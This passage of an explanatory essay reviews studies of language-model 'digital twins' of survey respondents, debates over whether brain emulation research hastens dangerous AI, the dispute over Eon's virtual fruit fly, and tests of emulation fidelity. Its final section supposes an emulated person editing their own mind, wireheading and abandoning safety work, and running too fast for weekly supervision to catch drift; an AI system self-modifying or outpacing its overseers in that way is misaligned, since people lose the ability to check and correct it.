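A twin given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a normalised accuracy of 0.71, or about 57 right answers in 100 for our person who repeats 80. The interview adds about 11 more. Most of this benefit doesn't require the full two-hour interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, normalised accuracy fell only to 0.79.

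The experiments gave a more mixed result. The same four of the five produced a clear effect in both the human participants and the twins, but the effects in the twins were far too large. In an experiment on how fairness affects people's feelings, the effect was almost four times as large in the twins as in the people.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and removing 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The interview-based twins now match 69.4% of answers, hardly more than in 2024, although the smaller set of questions makes the comparison inexact. Adding people's answers to other survey questions helped more. In a check on 200 participants, twins given both the interview and those survey answers matched 73% of the participants' answers, compared with 61% for twins given only demographic details. The participants themselves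 matched 80% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

The main disappointment is the games, which measured what people did with real money, such as how much they shared with a stranger. No interview or survey helped the twins predict these choices. Assuming that everybody would make the average choice worked about as well as using the twins.

Three of the researchers, including Park and Liang, co-founded Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. CVS cites the study as evidence for Simile's technology. But Simile's commercial twins must rely on other data, because Stanford holds the interviews and the participants agreed only to academic use.

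### A harder test with unfamiliar questions

Researchers at Columbia University built a public alternative called Twin-2K-500, which contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. The questions cover personality, reasoning and economic preferences, among other topics, and took each person nearly two and a half hours to answer. In a first test, digital twins built from this data matched 72% of the answers the researchers had held back, or 88% after adjusting for how often people repeated their own answers when asked again. But the researchers had not compared these twins with simpler ones built only from demographic details.

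Peng, Gui and colleagues made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to luxury shopping, and registered 164 outcomes in advance. Many of the questions were new, so their results could not have been in the language model's training data.

They scored a twin's accuracy by how close its answer was to the person's. On a 1-to-7 scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between the twins' and people's answers to each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

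| What the twin had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a seven-point scale, the full twins' predictions were off by about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 1.6 for a language model given no information about the person. Hundreds of personal answers therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, and the improvement over demographic facts could easily be due to chance.

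The correlation improved more, but it is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Peng and colleagues tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the average correlation above 0.232. They also trained an ordinary statistical method on up to 650 people's real answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the personal data. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and preferences may not help much in predicting whether they will share a particular news article.

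The Stanford and Columbia teams asked about different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Park and colleagues mostly asked about settled attitudes and facts about people's lives, and their best twins had seen the person's other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Twins seem to do well when a new question resembles something the person has already discussed, and much less well when it doesn't. Park and colleagues make a similar point, saying that an interview about fashion would be little use for predicting how someone exercises.

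Familiar experiments can also make twins seem more accurate than they are. Peng and colleagues tested whether people stick with the default option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment, which was probably in the language model's training data, but not in a new one.

### Do twins lean to the left?

DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a project page from the Columbia group, reports a "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of people led to more progressive answers. This would be a serious fault in a tool for testing public policy, because adding detail would make the results more biased.

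Other evidence doesn't show a consistent lean in one direction. Peng and colleagues found that twins said they were more willing than their originals to pay taxes for healthcare, but also less concerned about companies using algorithms to hire people. In the revised Stanford study, the best twins had almost no political lean. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built its own twins, which were too favourable to President Trump. The lean probably depends on the model and on how the developers describe each person, so a customer would need to check each product for it.

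### Predicting a population's average

CVS can get a useful average from twins that are poor copies of individual patients, as long as their errors cancel out. If most of the twins are wrong in the same direction, the average will be wrong too, and adding more twins of the same kind won't correct it.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports the most direct test of this. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 detailed profiles and asked the resulting twins nearly 300 questions that a human panel had answered at about the same time. The twins' results were off by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 on about 28% of the questions. A random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

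Events since the model's training are one cause of error. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), approval of Trump among real people fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while approval among their twins was 46% both times. Most of the error came from the twins of Republicans, who approved of Trump much more than the real Republicans did. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that twins generally exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

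Twins also agree with each other too much. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), about 42% of American adults think China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, but 98% of the twins gave that answer. A company that relied on such a panel could easily miss a large minority of its customers.

The twins also know too much. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found that 98% of them correctly said that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of adults. On opinion questions, the twins chose "not sure" only a quarter as often as people did, even though Pew had told them that not knowing was realistic. This is a problem for uses like CVS's, because a twin that understands too much is a poor judge of whether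 people would find the instructions on a medicine bottle confusing.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a different approach that has done better: a small model, trained on survey results, that predicts how groups answer without interviews. On new questions from the kinds of survey it was trained on, about 4.5% of a group would have had to change their answers for the prediction to be exactly right. Using the national result for every group gave an error of about 5.6%, so the model was only slightly better than this simple guess. Claude Opus 5.5, after seeing a few examples, beat the model on a separate set of new questions, with an error of 3.3%.

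These errors are far smaller than Pew's, though the two projects used different questions and measures. Learning from real survey results probably explains part of the difference. If so, twins will work best as an addition to regular polling, because a company that stopped surveying real people would slowly lose the data that kept its twins accurate.

The companies' own figures are much better. Simile claims to be 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the group, according to The Next Web, and CVS Health says its twins agreed with its known findings up to 95% of the time. Pew tested its own twins, not Simile's, so Simile's could be better. CVS also feeds the results of past research into its twins, so matching known findings is good evidence of accuracy only if CVS kept those findings out of the data. An outside group could test Simile's accuracy fairly easily by asking it to forecast surveys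 that hadn't yet taken place.

### Predicting one named person

Some people would like a digital twin that could negotiate, work or go on dates for them. ZenML's *Building Digital Twins at Population Scale*, a summary of Simile's methods, describes predicting individuals as harder than predicting groups.

The best evidence in favour comes from the revised Stanford study. On survey questions, the twins built from the most information agreed with their own person 73% of the time, but with a twin given no personal information only 64% of the time, so they had picked up something personal. The study found no such success when real money was involved. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so someone unusual should expect a less accurate twin.

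A proper test would need an outside group with no stake in the result. The group would write questions new to both the twins and the people they simulate, and include real choices, such as whether to accept a job offer or how to divide some money. The developers would hand over the twins' predictions before the people chose. The group would then check whether each twin predicted its original better than the twins of other people of the same age, sex, education and politics did. If it didn't, the twin would contain very little information about its original beyond what is true of similar people. Guesses from a spouse or close friend would provide a useful human standard for comparison.

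The group should repeat the test a year later without updating the twins, because people change jobs, fall ill and change their minds. It should also publish the result for each person, since a good average could hide some very inaccurate twins. The score a twin needs depends on what it is used for. One that answers a doctor's questions for an unconscious patient has to be right more often than one that recommends films, which can be wrong a third of the time.

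### Being that person

Passing this test would show only that a twin can predict a person's answers. The twin does so without reproducing how the person's brain arrives at them, much as a biographer who has read all of a politician's letters may predict her votes very well without becoming the politician.

The existing studies don't even show that a twin could pass for its original. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, points out that the 85% result measures only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, and doesn't show that the twin would convince a judge who talked to it or someone close to the person, or that the likeness would last.

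Relatives would probably notice the gaps in the twin's memory first. A person remembers thousands of days, and a transcript of 6,491 words can mention very few of them. If a sister asked the twin about a childhood holiday the interview didn't cover, it would have to admit that it didn't know or make up a plausible answer.

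## The case against brain emulation research: it feeds AI, or it comes too late

Even people who would welcome an emulation that kept a person's memories may oppose the research needed to make one. Some fear that the research will give AI developers dangerous discoveries long before anyone has emulated a whole person. Others think it isn't worth funding because they expect it to achieve too little before AI overtakes people.

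### How unfinished emulations could strengthen AI

The fullest statement of the fear about dangerous discoveries is a post on the LessWrong forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Its author believes that superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity, and wants to delay it for as long as possible. The author would welcome a finished emulation, since a copied person who could improve their own mind might find a way to protect everyone else from AI. The trouble is what researchers would have to discover first:

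1. Some parts and processes of the brain are much harder to scan or model than others. Researchers will master them gradually, so they will be able to build partial emulations long before they can build a whole person.
2. Some of these partial emulations will contain part of what makes human brains powerful. If none did, the researchers would still be a long way from a whole person.
3. AI developers don't need a piece of a brain to behave like a person. They can enlarge it, combine it with their own software and train it until it is useful.
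4. A safe emulation needs nearly everything, including whatever makes a person decent as well as clever, so it is much harder to finish.
5. A project is therefore likely to produce something AI developers can use and then stall, or take many more years, before it produces a person who could help.
6. Faster progress in AI makes catastrophe more likely, so the research does harm until it fully succeeds.

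In the author's words, solving "anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems" would be quite bad.

Even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as a partial emulation in this sense, and the author is just as worried about the methods for making such a model. One commenter objected that an emulated mouse would never turn into a superintelligence, however long it ran. The author agreed that the mouse itself was not the danger, but argued that someone else could copy its cortex, make it many times larger and train it as an AI while its makers were still working toward emulating a human.

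The author thinks something similar has already happened in AI safety. Researchers who wanted to make AI safe published ideas about how powerful AI might work, and the author thinks this sped up AI while the safety problem remained unsolved.

The argument depends on AI developers being able to use part of an emulated brain without the rest. Nobody knows whether a well-modelled piece of cortex would be useful on its own, like an engine taken out of a car, or useless, like half an engine. The author concedes that partial emulations may be much harder to exploit than the post assumes, and acknowledges having formed these views recently and not being a neuroscientist.

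### Secrecy, pure copying and frozen emulations

A project could try to keep its discoveries secret until it had emulated a whole person. The author finds this implausible because the project would be large and difficult and would take many years. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders who merely heard that something was possible would try it too. Secrecy would also be hard because the field's few researchers are now scattered across separate university laboratories, according to Schons's essay for Asimov Press.

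Another idea is to copy a brain without understanding it. If a machine could record every atom in a brain, a team could simulate the atoms without learning how the brain thinks. No such machine exists. The author expects any real project to need shortcuts and tests on small pieces, and points out that a team able to copy a whole brain could also copy a chunk of cortex. The author admits to giving little argument that pure copying would fail, but the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues offers some support for that claim. They expect that recording every cell in a living human brain will probably never be possible, so a team would have to fill the gaps with animal data or machine learning.

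A team could also settle for a frozen emulation without working out the update rules, which probably include much of what AI developers would want. Such a copy might match a person for thirty seconds but not for ten minutes, and the author thinks it would be about as useful as the language models we already have. Another commenter suggests combining many copies that each work for about thirty seconds. The author asks how they would improve on existing AI systems, which can work for much longer.

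The post cites Flourish as evidence that AI developers would use what emulation researchers found. One of Flourish's neuroscientists says the company wants to collect data to "support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. According to the post, a second group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. If an emulation project found a cheaper way to scan or model the cortex, both groups would have good reason to adopt it.

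This shows demand for such discoveries, but investors may be wrong about how much these would improve AI. If Flourish works out on its own how the brain learns, an emulation project will also have fewer discoveries left to reveal. The author accepts this and says a race to finish emulating a whole person might then make sense.

### Would a map of the brain show how it learns?

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that better brain maps would make AI safer. He expects them to reveal a lot about the brain's system of rewards and motives, which could help people give AI good motives. He expects them to reveal much less about how the brain learns, knowledge that would mainly help people make AI more capable. He hopes scientists will work out the cortex later rather than sooner, so he shares part of the LessWrong author's fear.

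A defender of brain mapping takes the argument further in the comments on the LessWrong post, saying that the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout. The commenter argues that a connectome is a snapshot of the cortex, which might reveal what an animal knows but not how the animal works out something new. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so the commenter thinks a complete map would add little.

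The regions behind innate drives, by contrast, contain a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all would take centuries. A connectome could show them which groups to study first.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Existing maps of parts of the brain leave out the deep structures most involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour, and mapping these structures could suggest better ways to train AI. Language models currently learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, but this training may improve their behaviour without changing the goals behind it.

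These are good reasons to map brains, but they don't justify trying to emulate a person. To build an emulation that can learn, researchers must find the brain's update rules as well as its wiring, and AI developers could use those rules too. The defender of mapping agrees that a project to emulate complete humans would probably do harm. The LessWrong author suspects that even publishing a connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

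Another commenter replies that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from neuroscience, so leaks from emulation research would hardly matter. The author answers that a copied person could protect us from AI only if the copy had some important ability that AI lacked. To make the copy, researchers would have to put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could use it too. This is a strong answer to anyone who wants emulations as a defence against AI, but it does not apply to someone who wants them for medicine.

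### The estimate of one day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo that relies mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, puts a number on the danger. Its author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before human-level AI exists would make that AI arrive about a day sooner. The calculation is in an appendix written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It multiplies two shares:

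days gained = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the investment's share of relevant neuroscience spending × 365

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The result of this calculation does not depend on how far away human-level AI is. If AI is twenty years away instead of ten, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute, but the $100 million is half as large a share of total neuroscience spending by then.

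The estimate of neuroscience's share comes partly from history. The appendix lists twenty major advances in AI and rates neuroscience's influence as strong in only two, the original idea of a neural network and a design widely used to recognise images. It rates the influence as weak in five and absent in thirteen, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Spending also suggests a small share. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and perhaps $2 billion to $4 billion on neuroscience about how brains compute. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of the money, AI companies would be foolish not to fund more of it. The memo's estimate is 3% on average, with zero as the most likely value.

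The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. The LessWrong author agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but says this is because neuroscientists have not yet found much worth taking. In 1935, someone using the memo's method would have concluded that nuclear physics had little to offer the electricity industry. The spending argument is also less convincing now that Flourish has raised five times the memo's hypothetical $100 million.

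The memo's figures for neuroscience spending are also inconsistent. The final calculation uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year, while the main text gives $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, because using the lower figure raises the central estimate only to about two days.

The high estimate averages a small chance of speeding up AI by years with a large chance of having no effect. It assumes a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience will produce a breakthrough that speeds up AI by five years. If relevant spending is $1.5 billion a year, $100 million has about a 1 in 750 chance of paying for that breakthrough, so the average speedup is two or three days.

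The most important assumption is that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than a dollar spent on other research into how brains compute. The LessWrong author thinks emulation is especially dangerous because it aims directly at the processes that make people intelligent. If emulation were a hundred times as useful to AI per dollar as the other research, the same $100 million would bring AI forward by about two and a half months. The memo gives no direct evidence on how the two compare.

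The estimate also covers only a small part of the cost of a human emulation. Schons expects the first one to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, which is doubtful, $30 billion would make AI arrive about eight months sooner.

### Whether emulation could arrive in time

According to Byrnes, people who worry about AI have long thought that achieving brain emulation before human-level AI would be desirable but is unrealistic. The memo agrees, and predicts human-level AI within twenty years and probably within five to ten.

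Schons expects a human emulation in the next few decades. He suggests that if researchers first succeed with a smaller brain, such as a fly's, a convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse model could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because it would combine data from many brains, and a copy of a particular person would come later.

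One of Eon's co-founders has given a much shorter estimate of five to ten years. This seems very unlikely, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain and Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. Even if the estimate were right, emulation would only arrive at about the time the memo's author expects human-level AI.

Sceptics often point out that scientists have had the roundworm's connectome for almost forty years and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. Schons replies that the worm is harder to emulate than it seems, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and no current software can track its neurons through all its twists. Some researchers would still start with a worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT, calls a small worm's nervous system the most promising route to emulation.

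AI might shorten these timelines. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of the coming progress in brain mapping. Schons is more cautious, because the work involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many of them involve handling tissue. The memo's author therefore asks how long emulation would take if superhuman AI arrived tomorrow and did all the thinking almost for free:

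| Step | Months | Why AI could not do it faster |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3–12 | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour | 2–4 | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, and imaging takes longer |

The steps mostly have to be done one after another. The memo estimates that they would take about six months in total if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but could easily take more than a year. Testing on monkeys before scanning a person would add time.

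Whether a year is too late depends on how fast AI improves during that year. According to the memo, AI is unlikely to stop improving just when it becomes good enough to help build an emulation, and the first emulations would probably be slow and expensive to run. If so, AI could already do most of their work better and more cheaply by the time they arrived. If governments paused AI at about human level, though, a year might be soon enough.

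### A pause in AI development

The memo's author regards a worldwide pause as the best case for emulation and estimates how much $100 million spent now would help. It would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days, because the field is too small to absorb much money quickly and superhuman AI would redo most of the work anyway. Those nine days matter only if the pause would have collapsed during them. Suppose the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and the money saves Δ months. Then:

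chance that the money makes the difference ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h is 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it is about 0.9%, which the memo's author reduces to 0.3% because the real timing is unlikely to be ideal. The author also assumes a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and countries would both agree to a pause, and that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three figures gives the reduction in risk from the $100 million, about three in a million.

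The memo does not weigh this benefit against the harm of speeding up AI, which the same money would do by about 0.8 days. Suppose an extra year of preparation for human-level AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. These numbers are all guesses, but they show that emulation research could do slight net harm even if it barely speeds up AI.

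A commenter on the LessWrong post proposes that governments fund emulation as the safest alternative once they have banned AI research. The post's author replies that emulation research is itself a form of AI research. A long pause would already be hard to maintain because small groups can keep discovering powerful new methods, and emulation projects would add to them.

### What would decide between the two arguments

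The LessWrong author assumes that emulation research is powerful enough to change the course of AI, while the memo's author assumes that it will achieve very little in time, so a critic can't use both arguments at full strength. The two also disagree about how soon human-level AI will arrive. The LessWrong author thinks it is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, which leaves much more time for leaked discoveries to matter and for someone to finish an emulation.

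Researchers could test whether brain wiring is useful to AI by training three networks on the same tasks with the same amount of computing: one with the wiring of a mapped piece of mouse cortex, one with the same connections shuffled at random, and an ordinary AI model of the same size. If the real wiring learned much faster than both of the others, the fear of partial emulations would look well founded. A failure would be less informative, because the important part may be the update rules and not the wiring. If the LessWrong post is right, though, publishing a success would itself do some of the feared damage by helping AI developers.

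Flourish's results may show whether the memo's 3% estimate is reasonable. The estimate will look too low if Flourish builds a more capable or efficient AI and can trace the improvement to its brain scans, and about right if Flourish spends its money and ends up using the same methods as other AI companies.

The best evidence on timing would be an emulated fly or larval zebrafish that learned from experience and still behaved like the real animal several days later. If researchers managed this within a few years, it would be more plausible that human emulation could arrive in time to matter. But they would also have worked out how a brain learns, and AI developers could use that discovery immediately.

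## Whether a copied brain would keep the person's mind and values

Eon's claim that a digital human is "aligned by definition" depends on the copy having the original's mind, which nobody can yet test on a person. The closest anyone has come is the fruit fly that Eon announced in March 2026, and the dispute about it shows how hard it would be to tell whether a copy was faithful.

### The fruit fly

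In a video from Eon Systems, a virtual fly follows taste cues across a sandpit towards food, stops to groom itself when dust builds up, then walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account published two days after the announcement, explains how Eon built the fly by joining existing parts.

The brain was a model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, had published with other scientists in 2024. Its 50 million connections come from the published connectome. Its neurons are very simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" models, which steadily lose some of the signal they have built up. A second published model covered part of the visual system. The body, called NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and came from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

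Eon's software connects brain and body in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens to the virtual body, such as a leg touching sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model works out how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The software reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One type sets the walking speed, for example, and two others steer.
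4. Controllers in the body turn these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

Andregg said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but did not say which behaviours he had counted or how he had scored them. The technical account gives no accuracy figure. Eon's original announcement, in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives a figure of 95% for Shiu's earlier model, which had no body.

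### What the critics said was missing

NeuroMechFly's controllers, rather than the brain model, move the legs of Eon's fly. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so it relies on these controllers, which their developers had already trained to imitate real flies. The newsletter essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a simple script could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

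The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, makes a related criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a body already able to walk will compensate for a brain model's mistakes, and that Eon's virtual world was so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing brain activity in the video is also misleading. It comes from the visual model, which Eon itself calls "decorative" because it had so little influence on the fly's behaviour.

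According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. In a public statement, he said that neuroscientists most lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing it will take years and possibly decades. In a real upload, he said, all the neurons would be active as they are in a living fly doing the same things.

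Eon concedes much of this. In its technical account, it acknowledges that the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said that the fly is "not a full blown copy". Andregg has defended his claim by saying that uploading comes in levels. But if a partial upload counts, Shiu's 2024 model was already one, and Eon's announcement was not the breakthrough it appeared to be.

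The most impressive result still comes from that earlier model. When researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to the neurons that control feeding. This is evidence that a connectome contains a lot of information about behaviour, even when its neurons are modelled very crudely. But feeding and grooming are reflexes that nearly all flies share, so the result provides no evidence about whether a copy would keep what one particular fly had learned, which is what matters most to someone hoping to copy a person.

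The fly's nerve cord, which Eon left out, may now be easier to add. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that researchers have mapped the fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord. They found that much of the control of walking and flying is spread across local circuits, which makes the cord an important omission.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

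Two weeks after Eon's announcement, neuroscientists at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike body may reveal little about the brain attached to it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly's body to the connectome of a roundworm, an animal with no legs.

Their software sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, matching sensors to neurons at random. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only this network, using trial and error, with higher scores for movements that more closely matched recordings of real flies. They left the worm's wiring unchanged.

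The result walked very much like a fly. The researchers call it scientifically meaningless because it reveals nothing about flies or worms. The network had learned to walk during training and needed only a sufficiently rich and changing signal from the worm.

The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews. The reviewers welcome the warning but raise some good objections. The researchers say a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but they didn't try one. Worms also wriggle rhythmically, so the training may have made use of a real biological rhythm. A task such as navigating by sight might have been much harder to fake. One reviewer also wonders how the researchers could have recognised that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way.

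The sphinx also differs from Eon's method because Eon chose many of its links by hand. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist quoted by The Transmitter, says that any random network might make NeuroMechFly walk, and that nobody can tell whether Eon's model is more accurate than a random network because the company hasn't published the details. Eon could test this fairly easily by shuffling the connections in its brain model and running the demonstration again. If the fly still groomed when it was dusty and ate when it found sugar, the real wiring would be contributing nothing to those behaviors.

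The same problem would be worse with a human copy. Its developers might use a language model to help turn its brain activity into sentences, as speech decoders for paralysed patients do. A powerful enough model could make a badly damaged copy sound thoughtful and kind, and relatives who talked to the copy might be hearing the language model instead.

### Tests that look inside the copy

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy from whether it counts as an emulation. A model can reproduce the right kind of mechanism and still be a poor match for the brain it came from. They say the field has no standard way to measure accuracy, and their survey deliberately leaves out whether a copy would preserve someone's personality.

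Some researchers want tests that go beyond predicting a brain's normal activity. One such test would silence the same group of neurons in a living animal and in its model, then compare how they respond. This is harder to pass by luck, because many models can fit the same recordings of ordinary activity, but most will probably make wrong predictions when someone interferes with the brain in a way the modellers didn't plan for.

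The Carboncopies Foundation also suggests checking particular circuits. Flies, for example, have an internal compass, a patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. A faithful copy should have the same compass, and that compass should work properly even when the fly is doing nothing.

The most detailed proposal for people comes from two Carboncopies researchers, Linssen and Koene (2025), whose *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* recommends two sets of tests. One compares the simulated network with a real brain on how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, and how closely different cells fire together. These tests can catch purely technical faults. For example, if the simulation uses time steps that are too long, its neurons start firing in unison when they shouldn't.

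The other set includes standard psychological tests. In the N-back task, the subject watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter shown a certain number of steps earlier. In the Stroop test, the subject might see the word "red" printed in green ink and have to name the ink's color. Testers would also ask about personal memories and professional skills. The aim is for the copy to match the original's results, including the bad ones, so a dyslexic person's copy should be dyslexic too.

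Linssen and Koene describe even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient". Scientists haven't agreed which tests to include or what score would be good enough. They also can't yet interpret most neural spikes, so they can't tell whether a difference between the copy and a real brain is trivial or disastrous.

Deciding when to test the copy is also difficult. Losing a body could change anyone's needs and personality, so Linssen and Koene see a case for testing the copy as soon as it starts running, before such changes confuse the comparison with the original person. Early testing makes sense for finding mistakes in the scan, but some of the most serious ones would probably not show up for weeks.

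### Why the rules of learning matter so much

Whether a copy kept its original's character over time would depend heavily on its update rules, which determine how experience changes it. A frozen emulation has no such rules, so it could not learn from hurting someone. It would be predictable, though, because its developers could keep restarting it from the same point.

An emulation that can learn has a different problem, because its update rules could be slightly wrong. Small chemical changes in living people suggest that such errors could matter a lot. SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, can change how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, can stop people forming new memories. Even losing a night's sleep affects mood and makes it harder to remember the day before. Linssen and Koene also describe a common variation in one gene that affects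 how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine and is associated with differences in working memory.

By contrast, many people can still talk and reason after losing a good deal of brain tissue, so the brain's moment-to-moment activity may tolerate errors better than its learning does. This evidence is only suggestive, since drugs affect moment-to-moment activity too. Most people who take an antidepressant also remain recognisably themselves. But a doctor can change the dose, whereas a wrong update rule would keep acting on the copy until someone noticed.

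Suppose a woman worries a little about whether her colleagues respect her. Each day, small incidents make the synapses behind this worry 5% stronger, and each night her brain weakens them by 5%. The two changes almost cancel out. The team that copies her gets everything right except the overnight rule, which weakens the synapses by only 4%. If the synapses start with a strength of 100:

| Time since the scan | Original's brain, had it lived on | Copy |
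|---|---|---|
| One minute | 100 | 100 |
| One day | 99.75 | 100.8 |
| 30 days | 93 | 127 |
| 12 weeks | 81 | 195 |

In the first minute the copy recognises her husband, remembers their wedding and passes every test. After a month she has started to read late replies as insults. After twelve weeks her worry is nearly twice as strong as it was, and she has stopped sharing her work because she believes her colleagues are plotting against her. If asked about her values, she still says she believes in honesty and fairness, but she no longer applies them as the original would have.

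The numbers are invented, and the real outcome could be much milder. Brains have ways of pulling synapses back towards a normal range, and these might stop the drift if the team had copied them correctly. A different mistake could make her calmer. But nobody could tell from a test on the first day which way she would change.

The scan itself could also damage her. Linssen and Koene note that software tracing a brain's wiring can miss synapses, which could erase or distort memories. Destructive scanning would leave no living original to compare with the copy.

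### Parts of the copy that never came from the person

Scientists will probably never record every cell in a living human brain, so the teams that build emulations will have to guess a lot. Some of these guesses already come from machine learning. In Eon's fly, for example, it was used to predict which chemical signals each neuron uses, and those predictions determine which neurons in the model excite others and which inhibit them.

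Some guesses of this kind are harmless. Many neurons of the same type probably behave in much the same way, so a good estimate for one will do for the others. Training the missing parts until the whole copy behaves like the person is dangerous, because the trained parts could make up for faults elsewhere, as the sphinx's network made up for having a worm's brain. The copy would then pass the tests it had trained on but might behave quite differently in situations the developers hadn't anticipated. Its human origin wouldn't be much reassurance, because the parts making the decisions might not have come from a human.

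### What could go wrong with a perfect copy

Even if a team somehow solved these problems and made a perfect copy of a decent person, the copy's safety would still depend on what happened to it afterwards.

The copy could change itself, or someone else could change it. Andregg advertises being "editable" as one of the benefits of uploading. Linssen and Koene explain that an operator could replace every neuron of one type with a different version while the emulation was running. An emulated person might do this to improve their memory or get rid of a fear. They might also stimulate their own reward centre directly, which is known as wireheading. They might then lose interest in everything else, including the safety work they were copied to do.

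Each change could also affect how the copy judged the next one. Someone who removed a little of their guilt to get through a difficult decision might then see less wrong with removing the rest. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as "not a stable resting point", although she says it may help people build safe AI. The ease of editing is a good reason to think she is right about the instability.

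These changes would be harder to catch in an emulation that ran faster than a living brain. At a hundred times the speed, it would live through twelve weeks in about 20 hours, so the worried woman in the example could become paranoid between one working day and the next. If a supervisor met her once a week, she would be nearly two years older at each meeting.

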